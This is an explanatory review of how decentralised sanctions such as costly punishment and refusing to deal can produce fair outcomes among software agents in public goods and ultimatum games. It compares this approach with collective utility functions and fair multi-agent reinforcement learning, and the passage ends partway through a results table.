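# Decentralised sanctions and fair outcomes in multi-agent social dilemmas

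## Social dilemmas and agents that will not cooperate

In a social dilemma, each participant gains by defecting, which means taking from the group or giving it nothing, yet all are worse off if everyone defects than if everyone cooperates. In overfishing, for example, each boat does better with a bigger catch, but the stock collapses when every boat takes one. The same problem arises among computer programs that share a network or a processor. Computer scientists call such programs agents, and a group of them a multi-agent system. The term "agent" is broad, and de Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck (2008), in *Fairness in multi-agent systems*, apply it to anything that acts autonomously in an environment to meet its objectives, including people and robots.

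One remedy is a central authority that sets and enforces quotas. Another is to let the participants discipline each other. A sanction is an action by one agent that makes another's conduct more or less rewarding, and sanctions are decentralised when the agents themselves decide on them and carry them out. People do this mostly by punishing exploiters or refusing to deal with them. *Human-inspired computational fairness* (de Jong and Tuyls, 2010) proposed building the same habits into software so that groups of agents could reach fair and near-optimal outcomes even when some members pursue only their own reward. De Jong and Tuyls tested the idea on two games that economists had long used with human subjects.

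### The public goods game

Each of n players holds an amount C and puts some or all of it into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by a factor r, which is greater than 1 and smaller than n, and divides the result equally among all n players, including those who put in nothing. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the contributions, player i ends the round with a net reward of

(r / n) × (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) − xᵢ

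The limits on r create the dilemma. Each unit in the pool makes the group richer because r is greater than 1, but the player who contributed it gets back only r/n of it, which is a loss because r is smaller than n.

De Jong and Tuyls give an example with two agents, C = 10 and r = 1.5, in which each agent contributes either everything or nothing.

| Contributions | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
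|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 10 and 0 | −2.5 | 7.5 | 5 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only the first agent contributes, the pool grows from 10 to 15 and each agent receives 7.5, so the first agent has a net loss of 2.5. An agent always gets 2.5 more by keeping its 10 than by contributing it. It gets 7.5 rather than 5 if the other agent contributes, and 0 rather than −2.5 if the other does not. In general, this temptation is C × (1 − r/n). Two agents that both contribute nothing are therefore in a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no agent can raise its own reward by changing its strategy alone. This outcome also has the lowest total reward in the table.

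The same problem arises in larger groups. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, a review article, describes a game in which four players can each invest €1 and the experimenter doubles the pot. If all four invest, each gains €1. If three invest, each of them gains €0.50 and the fourth gains €1.50. If only one invests, that player loses €0.50 and the other three gain €0.50 each.

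Human players usually start out fairly cooperative. Over repeated rounds they notice that those who give less earn more, and they cut their own contributions until little is left. According to de Jong and Tuyls, contributions stay high when players may fine each other after each round, giving up a small amount c to reduce another player's reward by a larger amount e. People use this option often. It is called costly punishment, or altruistic or peer punishment. The term "altruistic" is partly justified because, in the experiments described in *Reward and Punishment in Minigames* (Sigmund, Hauert and Nowak, 2001), both the fine and the punisher's fee go to the experimenter, so the punisher recovers nothing, and many players punish even when they will not meet the offender again.

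Five symbols keep the same meaning from here on:

- C is the amount each player can contribute.
- r is the factor that multiplies the pool.
- n is the number of players.
- c is what a punisher pays to impose a fine.
- e is what the fine takes from the agent on the receiving end.

Some authors, Sigmund and colleagues among them, write c for the cost of cooperating. Here it is always the price of punishing.

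### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. They split the money as proposed if the responder accepts, and both get nothing otherwise. A responder who cares only about money should take any positive amount, so a proposer who expects this should offer the smallest amount possible.

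In practice, proposers in ultimatum games offer 40% of the sum on average, and responders reject about 16% of offers, according to *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen, 2004), which pooled 75 results from 37 papers. When the sum is larger, proposers offer a smaller share and responders reject less often. Responders' behaviour differs across regions of the world, but the study found no such difference among proposers. *Cooperative Equilibrium beyond Social Dilemmas* (Capraro, Polukarov and colleagues, 2015) reports that the vast majority of offers lie between 30% and 50%, with almost none below 20%. The survey *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) notes that acceptance falls quickly towards zero for offers under 20%, and that proposers earn the most, after accounting for rejections, by offering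 40% or half.

*Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game* (Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues, 2014) reports two large experiments in which the same people played both the ultimatum game and a dictator game, where one player divides the money and the other has no say. Some of those who rejected low offers in the ultimatum game divided the money fairly in the dictator game, but others were spiteful. Rejecting a low offer is therefore not always a defence of fairness, and a designer who copies human rejections without considering the motives may copy both types.

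Researchers disagree about whether the ultimatum game is a social dilemma. De Jong and Tuyls treat it as one but acknowledge that others do not, citing Larrick and Blount's *The claiming effect* (1997) as an example. Güth and Kocher give the main reason for doubt, which is that the players are dividing a fixed sum and can waste any of it only if the responder rejects the offer. In a public goods game, by contrast, cooperation increases the sum.

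Sigmund and colleagues reduce the public goods game and the ultimatum game to two choices per role. In the reduced public goods game, each player chooses whether to send the other a gift, and then whether to fine the other for sending nothing. In the reduced ultimatum game, the proposer offers either a high share h or a low share l of a total of 1, and the responder accepts either both offers or only the high one. Offering h instead of l amounts to a gift of h − l. Rejecting a low offer amounts to a fine, because the responder gives up l and the proposer loses 1 − l. With h = 0.5 and l = 0.2, the gift is worth 0.3, and the responder pays c = 0.2 to impose a fine of e = 0.8. The reduced ultimatum game is therefore a special case of the reduced public goods game with punishment, and the same equations describe both. De Jong and Tuyls base their classification on this result.

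The proof supports a weaker conclusion than the one drawn from it. In the ordinary public goods game, the receiver gains more from a gift than the giver loses. In the ultimatum version the two amounts are equal, so generosity creates no surplus. Suppose two players take turns as proposer and accept every offer. Over two rounds, each collects a total of 1 whether both offer 0.5 or both offer 0.2. Nobody is worse off when everyone is stingy, so the game does not strictly meet the definition of a social dilemma. The sanction does carry over, because rejection works exactly like a fine. The ultimatum game is therefore a good place to study whether fines produce an even division, but it cannot show whether they raise the total payoff.

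### Refusing to deal, and who pays for sanctions

The other human sanction that de Jong and Tuyls build into their agents is withholding action, which means refusing further interaction with an exploiter, even where that interaction might have benefited the agent that refuses. If the agents form a network and each deals only with its neighbours, an agent can cut its link to an exploiter and connect to another agent, which researchers call rewiring. A fine takes effect at once, whereas exclusion takes away the exploiter's future chances to exploit the partners it loses.

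Both sanctions reduce the payoff of the agent that uses them. The punisher loses c, and the agent that walks away gives up whatever it would have gained from the next deal. If the exploiter then behaves better, other agents get most of the benefit. Each agent therefore does best to cooperate and leave the punishing to someone else, which is called second-order free-riding. If all agents reason this way, nobody punishes and the original dilemma returns. People do punish, and researchers have offered many explanations, but De Jong and Tuyls judged that none of those available to them led to stable cooperation.

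### Open systems

A designer who writes every agent in a small system can avoid much of this problem by programming them all to contribute. This does not work in an open system, where agents built by other people can enter. Those agents may follow their own reward or be built to exploit the agents already there.

Shared computing resources are the standard example. De Jong and Tuyls mention bandwidth, memory and processor time, and single out load balancing, which means spreading work across machines. Imagine twenty companies whose programs run on one server. At busy times, each program can hold back jobs that are not urgent or send everything at once. If all twenty hold back, the urgent work gets through quickly. A program that sends everything gets ahead by delaying the others, but if they all do it, the server clogs and everyone waits. No company can rewrite another's program, but its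 own program can stop exchanging data with one that sends everything, or give up some of its own processor time to slow that program down.

The ultimatum game also has a counterpart in software that serves people. A customer who finds the service unfair can switch to another provider, even if switching is inconvenient, and the original provider then earns nothing from them.

Earlier computer scientists often started from a collective utility function, a formula that combines all agents' results into one score for the group, and looked for procedures that maximise it. An agent outside the designer's control has no reason to care about that score, but it has a reason to care about sanctions, because they change what it earns. De Jong and Tuyls add that the designer must set up an environment in which punishment and withholding can affect every agent, including outside agents, since a fine has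 no effect on a program that can ignore it. The agents may decide for themselves when to punish, but someone still has to write the rules that make punishment enforceable.

### Learning from reward

Sanctions can change the behaviour of an agent that nobody can reprogram, provided it learns. A reinforcement learning agent tries actions, receives a score for each, and shifts towards those that scored better. It doesn't need a model of the game or a notion of fairness.

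The learners in de Jong and Tuyls's simulations learn with a bell curve over possible actions. Each agent compares the result of its current average action with that of an action drawn at random from the curve. If the random action did better, the average moves towards it. The curve also widens or narrows as the agent learns, and ends up tightly concentrated on one action. Suppose such a learner plays the two-agent game above with an average contribution of 5 and tries 4. If the other agent's contribution stays the same, the learner earns 0.25 more, so its average moves down. Many such steps bring its contribution to zero.

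A fine can make cooperation the better choice even for an agent that cares only about its own reward. Against a partner that contributes 10, an agent that gives nothing earns 7.5. If it is sure to be fined e = 3, it earns only 4.5, which is less than the 5 it would have earned by contributing everything.

Reward here is what an agent receives from the task. Utility is that reward adjusted for how the agent values others' rewards. An agent with a fairness-minded utility might value a reward of 7.5 less if its partner lost 2.5 in the same round. De Jong and Tuyls give utilities of this kind to the agents they control, so that those agents have a motive to punish. An outsider may not adjust its reward this way, in which case a fine can influence it only through the reward itself.

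### Cooperation, efficiency and fairness

Writers on this subject often call outcomes "good" or "desirable" without distinguishing the goals of cooperation, efficiency and fairness. Agents cooperate when they choose the action that helps the group even though it reduces their own reward. Efficiency concerns the total reward the group collects, and fairness concerns how that total is divided.

In the two-agent public goods game, full contribution achieves all three goals: both agents cooperate, the total reaches its maximum of 10, and each agent gets half. That is probably why the goals are easy to confuse. But the outcome in the bottom row of the table is just as equal as the one in the top row, since both agents get nothing, so an agent that measured success only by equality would have no reason to prefer either.

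In the ultimatum game, a responder who accepts a 99 to 1 split makes the outcome efficient but very unequal, while one who rejects it leaves both players equal, with nothing. Güth and Kocher recall that the first ultimatum experiment, which Güth and two students published in 1982, included a second, now mostly forgotten game designed to separate equality from efficiency. The proposer sorted chips of two colours, worth different amounts to each player, into two bundles, and the responder chose a bundle. Players could equalise their earnings with or without reducing the total.

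Sanctions can also increase cooperation while reducing efficiency, because both the agent that imposes a fine and the agent that receives it lose reward. If the first loses c = 1 and the second loses e = 3, each fine removes 4 units from the group. Three fines remove 12 units, more than the 10 that two agents earn from a round of full cooperation.

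## Earlier computational models of fairness and what they require

Before de Jong and Tuyls turned to sanctions, computer scientists usually treated fairness as a quantity to maximise and measured it with collective utility functions from welfare economics. This works well if the agents follow a procedure that leads to the function's highest value.

### Scoring an outcome

Endriss (2010), in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*, defines the common collective utility functions. The utilitarian score is the sum of the utilities, which ranks outcomes in the same order as the average. The egalitarian score is the utility of the worst-off agent. The Nash product multiplies the utilities together, so it rises with the total and when agents share the same total more evenly. For example, utilities of 4 and 4 give 16, while 2 and 6 give 12. Moulin's textbook *Fair Division and Collective Welfare* (2003)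 singles out these three as the main results of an axiomatic analysis, which starts from properties a good score should have.

Endriss also defines the k-rank dictator score, which is the kth-lowest utility among the n agents. It equals the egalitarian score when k = 1 and the best-off agent's utility when k = n.

Here are the four scores for the two-agent public goods game with C = 10 and r = 1.5, taking each agent's reward as its utility.

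| Contributions | Rewards | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Nash product, negatives set to 0 | k-rank dictator, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 5 and 5 | 10 | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| 10 and 0 | −2.5 and 7.5 | 5 | −2.5 | 0 | 7.5 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The utilitarian, egalitarian and Nash scores all rank full contribution first, but they differ on second place. The utilitarian score, which is total reward, ranks one-sided defection above no contributions. The egalitarian score, which is the minimum reward, ranks one-sided defection last because the lone contributor's reward is negative. The Nash score, which is the product of rewards, ranks the two equally.

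That tie arises because de Jong and Tuyls set the −2.5 to zero, since the Nash product only makes sense if no utility is negative. Without this adjustment, the product for one-sided defection is −2.5 × 7.5 = −18.75. Full contribution still scores highest after the adjustment, but a loss of 250 would be treated the same as a loss of 2.5. Leaving the negatives in is worse, because two of them multiply to a positive. If neither agent contributes and each fines the other twice, at c = 1 and e = 3 per fine, both end on −8 and the product is 64, well above the 25 for full cooperation.

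Another option is to count everything an agent holds at the end, including the 10 it started with. The products are then 225 for full contribution, 131.25 for one-sided defection and 100 for no contributions. This breaks the tie and ranks one-sided defection above no contributions. The order can change because, as Endriss explains, the Nash ranking, unlike the utilitarian one, depends on where each agent's zero is set. The survey *Issues in Multiagent Resource Allocation* (2006), by Chevaleyre et al., suggests measuring gains over the starting position and considering only outcomes that improve on it for someone and leave nobody worse off. That rules out one-sided defection before any products are calculated, because the contributor ends up worse off. This seems a better reason to reject it than a result that depends on the choice of zero.

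With k = 2, the k-rank dictator score selects one-sided defection, because it counts only the payoff of the agent that earns 7.5. De Jong and Tuyls mention this as an example of picking the wrong function, but Chevaleyre et al. recommend the same score for a distributed computation in which several agents work towards their own goals and the designer needs just one of them to finish quickly.

The public goods game is an easy test for the other three scores, since the outcome with the largest total is also an equal one. Chevaleyre et al. give a harder case, with two agents and three indivisible items. One agent values the items at 18, 12 and 8, and the other values them at 15, 8 and 12. If the first agent gets only the first item and the second agent gets the rest, the utilities are 18 and 20, which gives the highest possible minimum. If the first agent gets the first two items, the utilities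 are 30 and 12, which gives the highest possible total (42, compared with 38). The Nash product is 360 in both cases, so it ranks the two allocations equally.

### Auctions, negotiation and mechanism design

Once the designer has chosen a score, the agents need a way to reach the outcome that scores best. One method is an auction, in which the agents bid for items or bundles and an auctioneer works out who gets what. In a Vickrey auction for a single item, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so bidders have no reason to understate what the item is worth to them. Auctions require an auctioneer that the agents trust and that has enough computing power.

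Agents can also allocate resources by negotiating with each other, without an auctioneer. In the Contract-Net protocol, one agent announces a task or resource, others bid, the first agent picks the best bid, and the winner confirms. Chevaleyre et al. describe a theorem by the computer scientist Tuomas Sandholm that if agents can compensate each other with money, any sequence of mutually beneficial deals over a finite set of items eventually reaches the highest total utility. The payments cancel out, so a deal that benefits everyone involved must raise the total. As long as the total is below its maximum, some further deal with suitable payments would benefit everyone involved. Since there are only finitely many ways to hand out the items, the agents must eventually run out of such deals, which can only happen at the maximum.

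But a single deal may have to involve many agents and items at once. Deals over one item at a time are guaranteed to reach the maximum only if every agent values a bundle at the sum of its items' values.

The theorem also assumes that agents carry out their deals. Two agents in the public goods game could agree to contribute everything, but each would still be tempted to keep its 10.

In mechanism design, the designer accounts for this temptation by writing rules under which each player does best by behaving as intended. De Jong and colleagues list the usual aims: players report their preferences truthfully, nobody loses by taking part, payments balance, and social welfare is high. In the two-agent game, a designer who controls the payments could charge 3 to any agent that keeps its 10. The charge is more than the temptation of 2.5, so even a selfish agent would contribute.

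This fine is centralised, so somebody has to observe the contributions and collect it. De Jong and colleagues add that real software agents lack the unlimited computing power that game theory assumes, and that the central calculation may be intractable. They also note that messages can use significant resources or contain errors, and that agents may join or leave.

### Load balancing by taking turns

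*Homo Egualis Reinforcement Learning Agents for Load Balancing* (Verbeeck, Parent and Nowé, 2003) came closer to the human-inspired approach. *Homo egualis* is a model of a person who dislikes inequality. The paper's agents learn to schedule jobs on shared processors, in a game with several Nash equilibria that may each favour a different agent.

Suppose two agents can each use a fast processor or a slow one, and they interfere with each other if both pick the fast one. Ordinary learners might settle into a pattern where the same agent always gets the fast processor. The agents that Verbeeck and colleagues designed learn a "periodical policy" instead, playing one equilibrium for a while and then switching to another so that their rewards even out. They only need to tell each other occasionally how well they are doing. In simulations with randomly arriving jobs and delayed rewards, they still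 found such a policy, and when the jobs were small, they learned a good mix of actions without communicating.

In *Exploring selfish reinforcement learning in repeated games with stochastic rewards*, Verbeeck, Nowé and colleagues (2007) developed the method further. An agent temporarily excludes some of its actions so that the group may find better combinations among the rest. They also tested the method on load balancing for real parallel applications. According to de Jong and colleagues, who include Verbeeck, inequity aversion motivated the design of these agents, but the agents do not calculate economists' formula for it. They learn to choose worse actions for a time so that agents that are behind can catch up.

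Taking turns needs little communication, but it cannot work in a public goods game. The only Nash equilibrium in that game is for nobody to contribute, so the agents have no second equilibrium to switch to. The method also relies on the leading agent to give up its advantage, so an outside program that didn't follow the method could keep the fast processor indefinitely.

### Learning a fair policy

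More recent work trains neural networks to do well on a fairness score. *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang and Lu, 2019) introduced FEN, a system in which each agent's reward combines efficiency with fairness relative to the group's average, which the agents estimate by exchanging messages. A controller within each agent decides when to pursue the agent's own reward and when to behave differently.

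Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, criticised FEN's measure of fairness, the standard deviation of the utilities divided by their mean. By that measure, an outcome where everyone gets 1 is as good as one where everyone gets 100. They required a score to have three properties:

- Impartiality: swapping two users' utilities leaves the score unchanged.
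- Efficiency: the score rises if somebody gains and nobody loses.
- Equity: the score rises if a better-off user passes some utility to a worse-off one, provided the transfer is smaller than the gap between them.

"Users" here are the people or groups that the system serves, who need not correspond one to one with the agents.

One score with all three properties is the generalised Gini function, which sorts the utilities from lowest to highest, multiplies them by decreasing weights, and adds up the results. Zimmer and colleagues used weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. In the two-agent public goods game, these weights give 3.75 for full contribution, 0.625 for one-sided defection and 0 for no contributions. The function needs no adjustment to handle the negative reward. Zimmer and colleagues also tried alpha-fairness, a family of scores that includes the logarithm of the Nash product, but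 could not apply it directly to their traffic and data-centre tasks because the rewards were negative.

Each agent has a self-oriented network, which learns to raise the reward of the agent's own users, and a team-oriented network, which learns to raise the welfare score. The team-oriented network takes as input the self-oriented network's output and the neighbours' estimated returns. The agent acts on the self-oriented network at the start of training, and the probability that it does so falls to zero by the halfway point. During training, the agents share estimates of how much better or worse than expected their actions turned out. The team-oriented network weights each estimate by how much the welfare score would change if the corresponding user gained a little. With the Gini weights, a gain for the worst-off user counts twice as much as the same gain for the next-worst-off user.

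In one experiment, ten Pac-Man-like characters grew larger and faster as they collected resources, which let early leaders pull further ahead. With Gini weights, the two-network agents collected more in total than FEN agents and shared it more equally. They also outperformed a version without the self-oriented network, so first learning to collect resources for itself seems to help an agent learn to share. In a simulation of nine traffic lights, the two-network method produced the lowest waiting times, while FEN failed to converge and had the longest overall waiting time. On a data-centre network with 16 hosts, a fixed rule that gave every host the same bandwidth was the most equal, but it performed worse overall than every learned policy except FEN.

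*Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists the minimum, the generalised Gini function and the Nash product as objectives for learning agents, and adds mediators to the game. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses the generalised Gini function, partly because its mathematical shape makes good solutions easier to find.

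*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts the same three properties and argues for maximising a score of the users' expected returns, rather than the expected score of their actual returns. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two users gets 10 and which gets nothing. Each user's expected return is 5, so the minimum expected return is 5. But one user gets nothing whichever way the coin lands, so the expected minimum is 0. The paper's approach would treat the coin toss as fair, which matters to a designer whose users cannot tolerate even one loss.

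### Four objections

De Jong and Tuyls accept that a collective utility function can identify a good outcome, but they give four reasons why it may not help in a social dilemma. Some agents may be unwilling to maximise it, the best outcome may be too hard to compute, the designer must choose among many functions, and a function does not by itself provide a policy.

The strongest objection is that some agents may be unwilling to cooperate. Zimmer and colleagues restrict their method to cooperative agents. Their agents decide whether to share partly from the returns that neighbours report, so an outside agent could report a low return, benefit from the others' restraint and give nothing back. Mechanism design avoids this objection because it assumes that agents are selfish, but it needs someone with authority over the rules. In a closed system, such as a city that runs all its own traffic lights,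 the problem does not arise and sanctions are unnecessary.

The objection about computation is weaker, because in the public goods game the best joint strategy can be found without scoring them all. De Jong and Tuyls point out that the number of joint strategies grows very quickly with the size of the system. If each of twenty companies can either hold back jobs or send everything, there are more than a million combinations, and if contributions can take any value there are infinitely many. But the total reward in the public goods game is always (r − 1) times the sum of the contributions, so it is highest when everyone contributes everything, however many agents there are. Everyone then earns the same, so no other outcome can have a higher minimum.

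Other problems are hard to solve exactly. Chevaleyre et al. report that deciding whether any allocation of indivisible items reaches a given total utility is NP-complete, which means that computer scientists expect no method to solve every large case quickly. That result concerns exact answers, whereas a learning agent improves its policy in small steps without scoring every combination. Zimmer and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions, their kind of learning ends up within a certain distance of the best score. The distance depends on estimation errors and on how much is lost by ignoring one agent's effect on the others. In a large public goods game, most of the benefit of a contribution goes to others, so this guarantee may be loose where the dilemma is sharpest. Still, the learners that de Jong and Tuyls propose also only approximate good outcomes. *Fair Policy Optimization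 in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) instead identifies which properties a welfare score needs for fair optimisation to be tractable.

De Jong and Tuyls doubt that the axioms behind these scores offer clear guidance in a social dilemma. The Nash product is scale-independent, meaning that its ranking stays the same if one agent measures its utility in different units, and they do not see why this would be useful in a public goods game. It is plausibly useful when agents report their rewards in different units. If the first agent reports in euros and the second in cents, the totals become 505 for full contribution and 747.5 when only the first agent contributes, so a utilitarian designer would mistakenly select the outcome that exploits the first agent. The Nash product, with negatives set to zero as before, still ranks full contribution first.

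The objection applies equally to the human-inspired approach, which also leaves a choice open. Its designer has to set alpha and beta, the weights on earning less and earning more than others. In experiments by de Jong and colleagues, two agents divided 100 in an ultimatum game where the second could not reject. With beta at 0.7 the first agent learned to share equally, and with beta at 0.3 it learned to keep everything. De Jong and Tuyls reply that designers can base such choices on observed human behaviour. This helps somewhat, but people's behaviour varies, and how students split ten euros is weak evidence about how programs should share a processor.

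The last objection, that a score does not supply a policy, is correct, and newer work confirms that deriving a policy from a score takes effort. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* notes that a nonlinear score of expected returns cannot be split into a reward for each step, because the value of a unit of reward depends on who ends up worst off over the whole run. Agents may also fail to coordinate even when they share an objective, since they still have to settle on the same optimum (*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, 2026). For example, two robots meeting in a corridor can pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, but not if one keeps left and the other keeps right.

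Procedures for closing the gap now exist, such as the one by Zimmer and colleagues. Fines do not give a learner a finished policy either. De Jong and Tuyls had to modify their learning rule because the sudden drop to zero after a rejection disrupted it. In their example, two agents bargain over 10, and a single update would have moved one agent's demand from 5 to 80 million, so they capped the step size. The advantage of fines is still that they influence selfish agents, which a score can do only if somebody attaches payments to it.

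### Axioms and guarantees

Standards of fairness are more explicit in the older models. Endriss describes basic requirements for ranking outcomes: treat all agents alike, respect unanimous preferences, ignore agents whom a choice does not affect, and never count a move towards equality as a loss. Under mild technical conditions, the utilitarian ranking is the only one that meets all these requirements and does not depend on where each agent's utility scale has its zero. For positive utilities, the Nash ranking is the only one that meets them and does not depend on the units of each agent's scale. A designer who knows which comparisons between agents are meaningful can therefore work out which ranking to use, and a critic can see which assumption to dispute.

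De Jong and Tuyls rely on simulations and human experiments instead, and they acknowledge that their approach will not work in every dilemma. It fails in the Traveller's Dilemma, for example, because neither player can punish the other. In that game, two travellers separately state the value of lost luggage, and the lower claim earns a bonus. Sandholm's theorem, by contrast, covers every negotiation that meets its conditions, including those nobody has simulated.

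Explicit rules also matter to the owners of software agents, who, as Chevaleyre et al. point out, would want to know a system's social rules before sending an agent in to negotiate. If the system maximises the minimum utility, its operator can explain this to the owner in one sentence. If the agents decide whom to fine, the owner also needs to know what they will regard as unfair.

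## Deciding when an agent has been treated unfairly

Before an agent fines another or stops dealing with it, it needs a way to tell exploitation from an ordinary bad result. De Jong and Tuyls start from a utility function, which turns everyone's rewards into a single number for each agent. The agent uses that number to answer three questions:

- Is this distribution of rewards fair to me?
- Am I willing to pay to punish a particular agent?
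- Do I want to deal with a particular agent?

The model is called a template because the designer still has to supply the utility function, the form of punishment and the means of refusing to deal. An agent makes its decisions by comparing utilities. It fines another agent, giving up c to make the other lose e, if doing so would raise its own utility. It refuses to deal with a partner if it expects a lower utility from playing than from not playing.

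### The utility of not taking part

An agent has been treated unfairly, or exploited, if its utility falls below u⁰, the utility it would have if it stayed out while the others went ahead. In the public goods and ultimatum games, an agent that stays out earns 0. De Jong and Tuyls assume that the others then earn 0 as well, so u⁰ is 0.

That assumption can fail with more than two players. Suppose one agent sits out a public goods game and earns nothing, while two others contribute everything and earn 5 each. If the absent agent loses 0.6 utility for each unit it earns below the others' average, its u⁰ is −3. It would then consider a deal fair even if it ended up with a utility of −2, because sitting out would be worse.

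An interaction among n agents is fair with an error margin of ε if no more than εn of them are exploited. At ε = 0, a single exploited agent makes the interaction unfair. At ε = 0.1, an interaction among 100 agents is still fair if ten are exploited, however badly those ten do and even if they are the same ten every time.

This condition tests whether agents feel exploited, not whether they receive equal rewards. A responder that cares only about its own reward accepts 1 out of 100, so a 99 to 1 split between two such agents is fair by the u⁰ test. A public goods game in which nobody contributes is also fair by this test, since everyone gets exactly what they would get by staying out. A designer who wants equality or high contributions has to build that preference into the utility function. However, owners of outside agents can choose a different function, and de Jong and Tuyls concede that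 they can do little about an agent that changes its function to cheat.

### The smallest acceptable share

For the ultimatum game, they use the inequity-aversion function that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999. If yᵢ is agent i's reward, its utility is

uᵢ = yᵢ − (α / (n − 1)) × Σ max(yⱼ − yᵢ, 0) − (β / (n − 1)) × Σ max(yᵢ − yⱼ, 0)

The first sum adds up how far other agents are ahead of agent i, and the second adds up how far others are behind it. Modellers usually set α higher than β, because people seem to mind being behind more than being ahead. They keep β between 0 and 1 because an agent with a negative β would enjoy being ahead, and one with β above 1 would throw away its own reward just to reduce its lead.

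In the two-agent public goods game with α = 0.6 and β = 0.3, a lone contributor has a reward of −2.5 and a utility of −8.5, far below the threshold of 0. The other agent has a reward of 7.5 but a utility of only 4.5. Its utility would have been 5 if it had also contributed, so an agent with these weights prefers to match a partner that contributes everything, and it also prefers to match one that contributes nothing.

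In the ultimatum game, the function implies a smallest acceptable share, which de Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck (2008), in *Artificial agents learning human fairness*, worked out for any number of agents. Suppose n agents divide a total of 1 and the worst-off agent gets s. The others hold 1 − s between them, so their leads over the worst-off agent add up to (1 − s) − (n − 1)s, or 1 − ns. Its utility is therefore

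s − α(1 − ns) / (n − 1)

This is at least 0 when

s ≥ α / (αn + n − 1)

How the others divide the rest makes no difference. If all agents have the same weights, the worst-off agent also has the lowest utility, so everyone will accept a division that it accepts. Here are the thresholds for α = 0.6.

| Agents | Smallest acceptable share | Equal share | Smallest as a fraction of equal |
|---|---|---|---|
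| 2 | 27.3% | 50% | 55% |
| 3 | 15.8% | 33.3% | 47% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 25% | 44% |
| 10 | 4.0% | 10% | 40% |
| 100 | 0.38% | 1% | 38% |

The last column falls towards α / (1 + α), which is 37.5%. With two agents, one gains whatever the other loses, so each lost unit widens the gap between them by two. In a large group, the gain is spread over many agents, so the gap to their average widens by little more than one. The same α therefore protects an agent less in a larger group.

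A designer can also derive α from the smallest share, s, that a person will accept. For two players, α = s / (1 − 2s), so someone who rejects every offer under 20% has an α of about 0.33, and someone who insists on 40% has an α of 2. No value of α makes an agent insist on more than half.

The other weight, β, determines whether the proposer shares voluntarily. Suppose a proposer already has half or more and takes one more unit. Its reward rises by 1, but its lead rises by 2 because the responder loses that unit. The proposer's utility therefore changes by 1 − 2β. If β is above 0.5, this change is negative, so the proposer stops at an even split. With β = 0.7, keeping 50 out of 100 gives a utility of 50, and keeping 60 gives only 46. With β = 0.3, keeping 60 gives 54, so the proposer keeps taking more until the responder would reject the offer.

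In larger groups, β must be higher to have this effect. If an agent takes one unit from an equal division among n agents, its leads over the others add up to n, and its utility changes by 1 − βn / (n − 1). It refrains only if β is above (n − 1) / n, which is 0.67 for three agents and 0.9 for ten. A β of 0.7 therefore guarantees an even split between two agents but not among ten.

### How the agents learn

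The agents do not solve these equations. They learn from repeated play, using the bell-curve learner described earlier, whose full name is a continuous action learning automaton. In the ultimatum game, its action is the amount it demands for itself. Each round, it scores its mean demand μ in a game in which all automata play their means, and a random demand x, drawn from a curve with spread σ, in a game in which they all play their random draws. It then makes two adjustments:

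1. It moves μ towards x if x scored better, and away from x if it scored worse. The size of the step is λ × (difference in scores / σ) × (distance from μ to x / σ), where λ is the learning rate.
2. It adjusts σ. The curve widens if a better x lay more than one σ away or a worse x lay closer than that, since either result suggests that the best demand is some way off. In the opposite cases it narrows. A separate term steadily pulls σ down, so that the automaton eventually settles on one demand.

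For example, suppose a proposer with β = 0.3, μ = 50 and σ = 5 draws x = 53. Its utility is 50 for the mean and 51.2 for the draw. With λ = 0.05, the mean rises by 0.05 × 0.24 × 0.6, or about 0.007.

This rule works well when scores change gradually, but in the ultimatum game they can change abruptly. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.3, a proposer that keeps 72.7 out of 100 has a utility of about 59. If it demands slightly more, the responder rejects and the utility drops to 0. σ may be tiny by then, and because the rule divides by σ twice, one rejection can move the mean far outside the possible range. De Jong and colleagues saw the mean reach minus one million. The jump to 80 million in de Jong and Tuyls's example has the same cause, but it should be 100 million, because they enter a reward of 4 for an agent that keeps 5. They added a cap that limits the difference in scores to σ in either direction,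 so at λ = 0.05, a draw two σ away from the mean can move the mean by at most 0.1.

The opposite problem arises where utility is flat. If the responder rejects both the mean demand μ and the random demand x, both score 0 and the automaton has nothing to learn from. De Jong and colleagues therefore replace the score of x with μ − x whenever that is larger. A draw below the mean then gets a small positive score and pulls the mean down, while a draw above the mean still scores 0. They call this a driving force in the later paper. It relies on the designer knowing that lower demands are easier to agree on, and in other tasks it may be less obvious how to leave a flat region.

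The two-agent ultimatum game worked without either change, but the Nash bargaining game did not. In the Nash game, both agents name a claim at the same time, and neither gets anything if the claims add up to more than the total. With the ordinary rule, the agents did not keep to a valid division in any of 1,000 runs. With the cap and the driving force, they kept to one in every run and ended with about 48 out of 100 each.

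### Three ultimatum games

De Jong and Tuyls report three experiments in which agents divided 100 in each of 2,000 games. The agents take portions in turn, and the last gets what remains. An agent rejects the division if its utility falls below 0, and then everyone gets 0. All agents had α = 0.6 and began from an equal split.

| Agents | β | Last agent's reward | Smallest amount it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
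| 2 | 0.7 | 50 | 27.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 27 | 27.3 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 15.8 | 15.8 |

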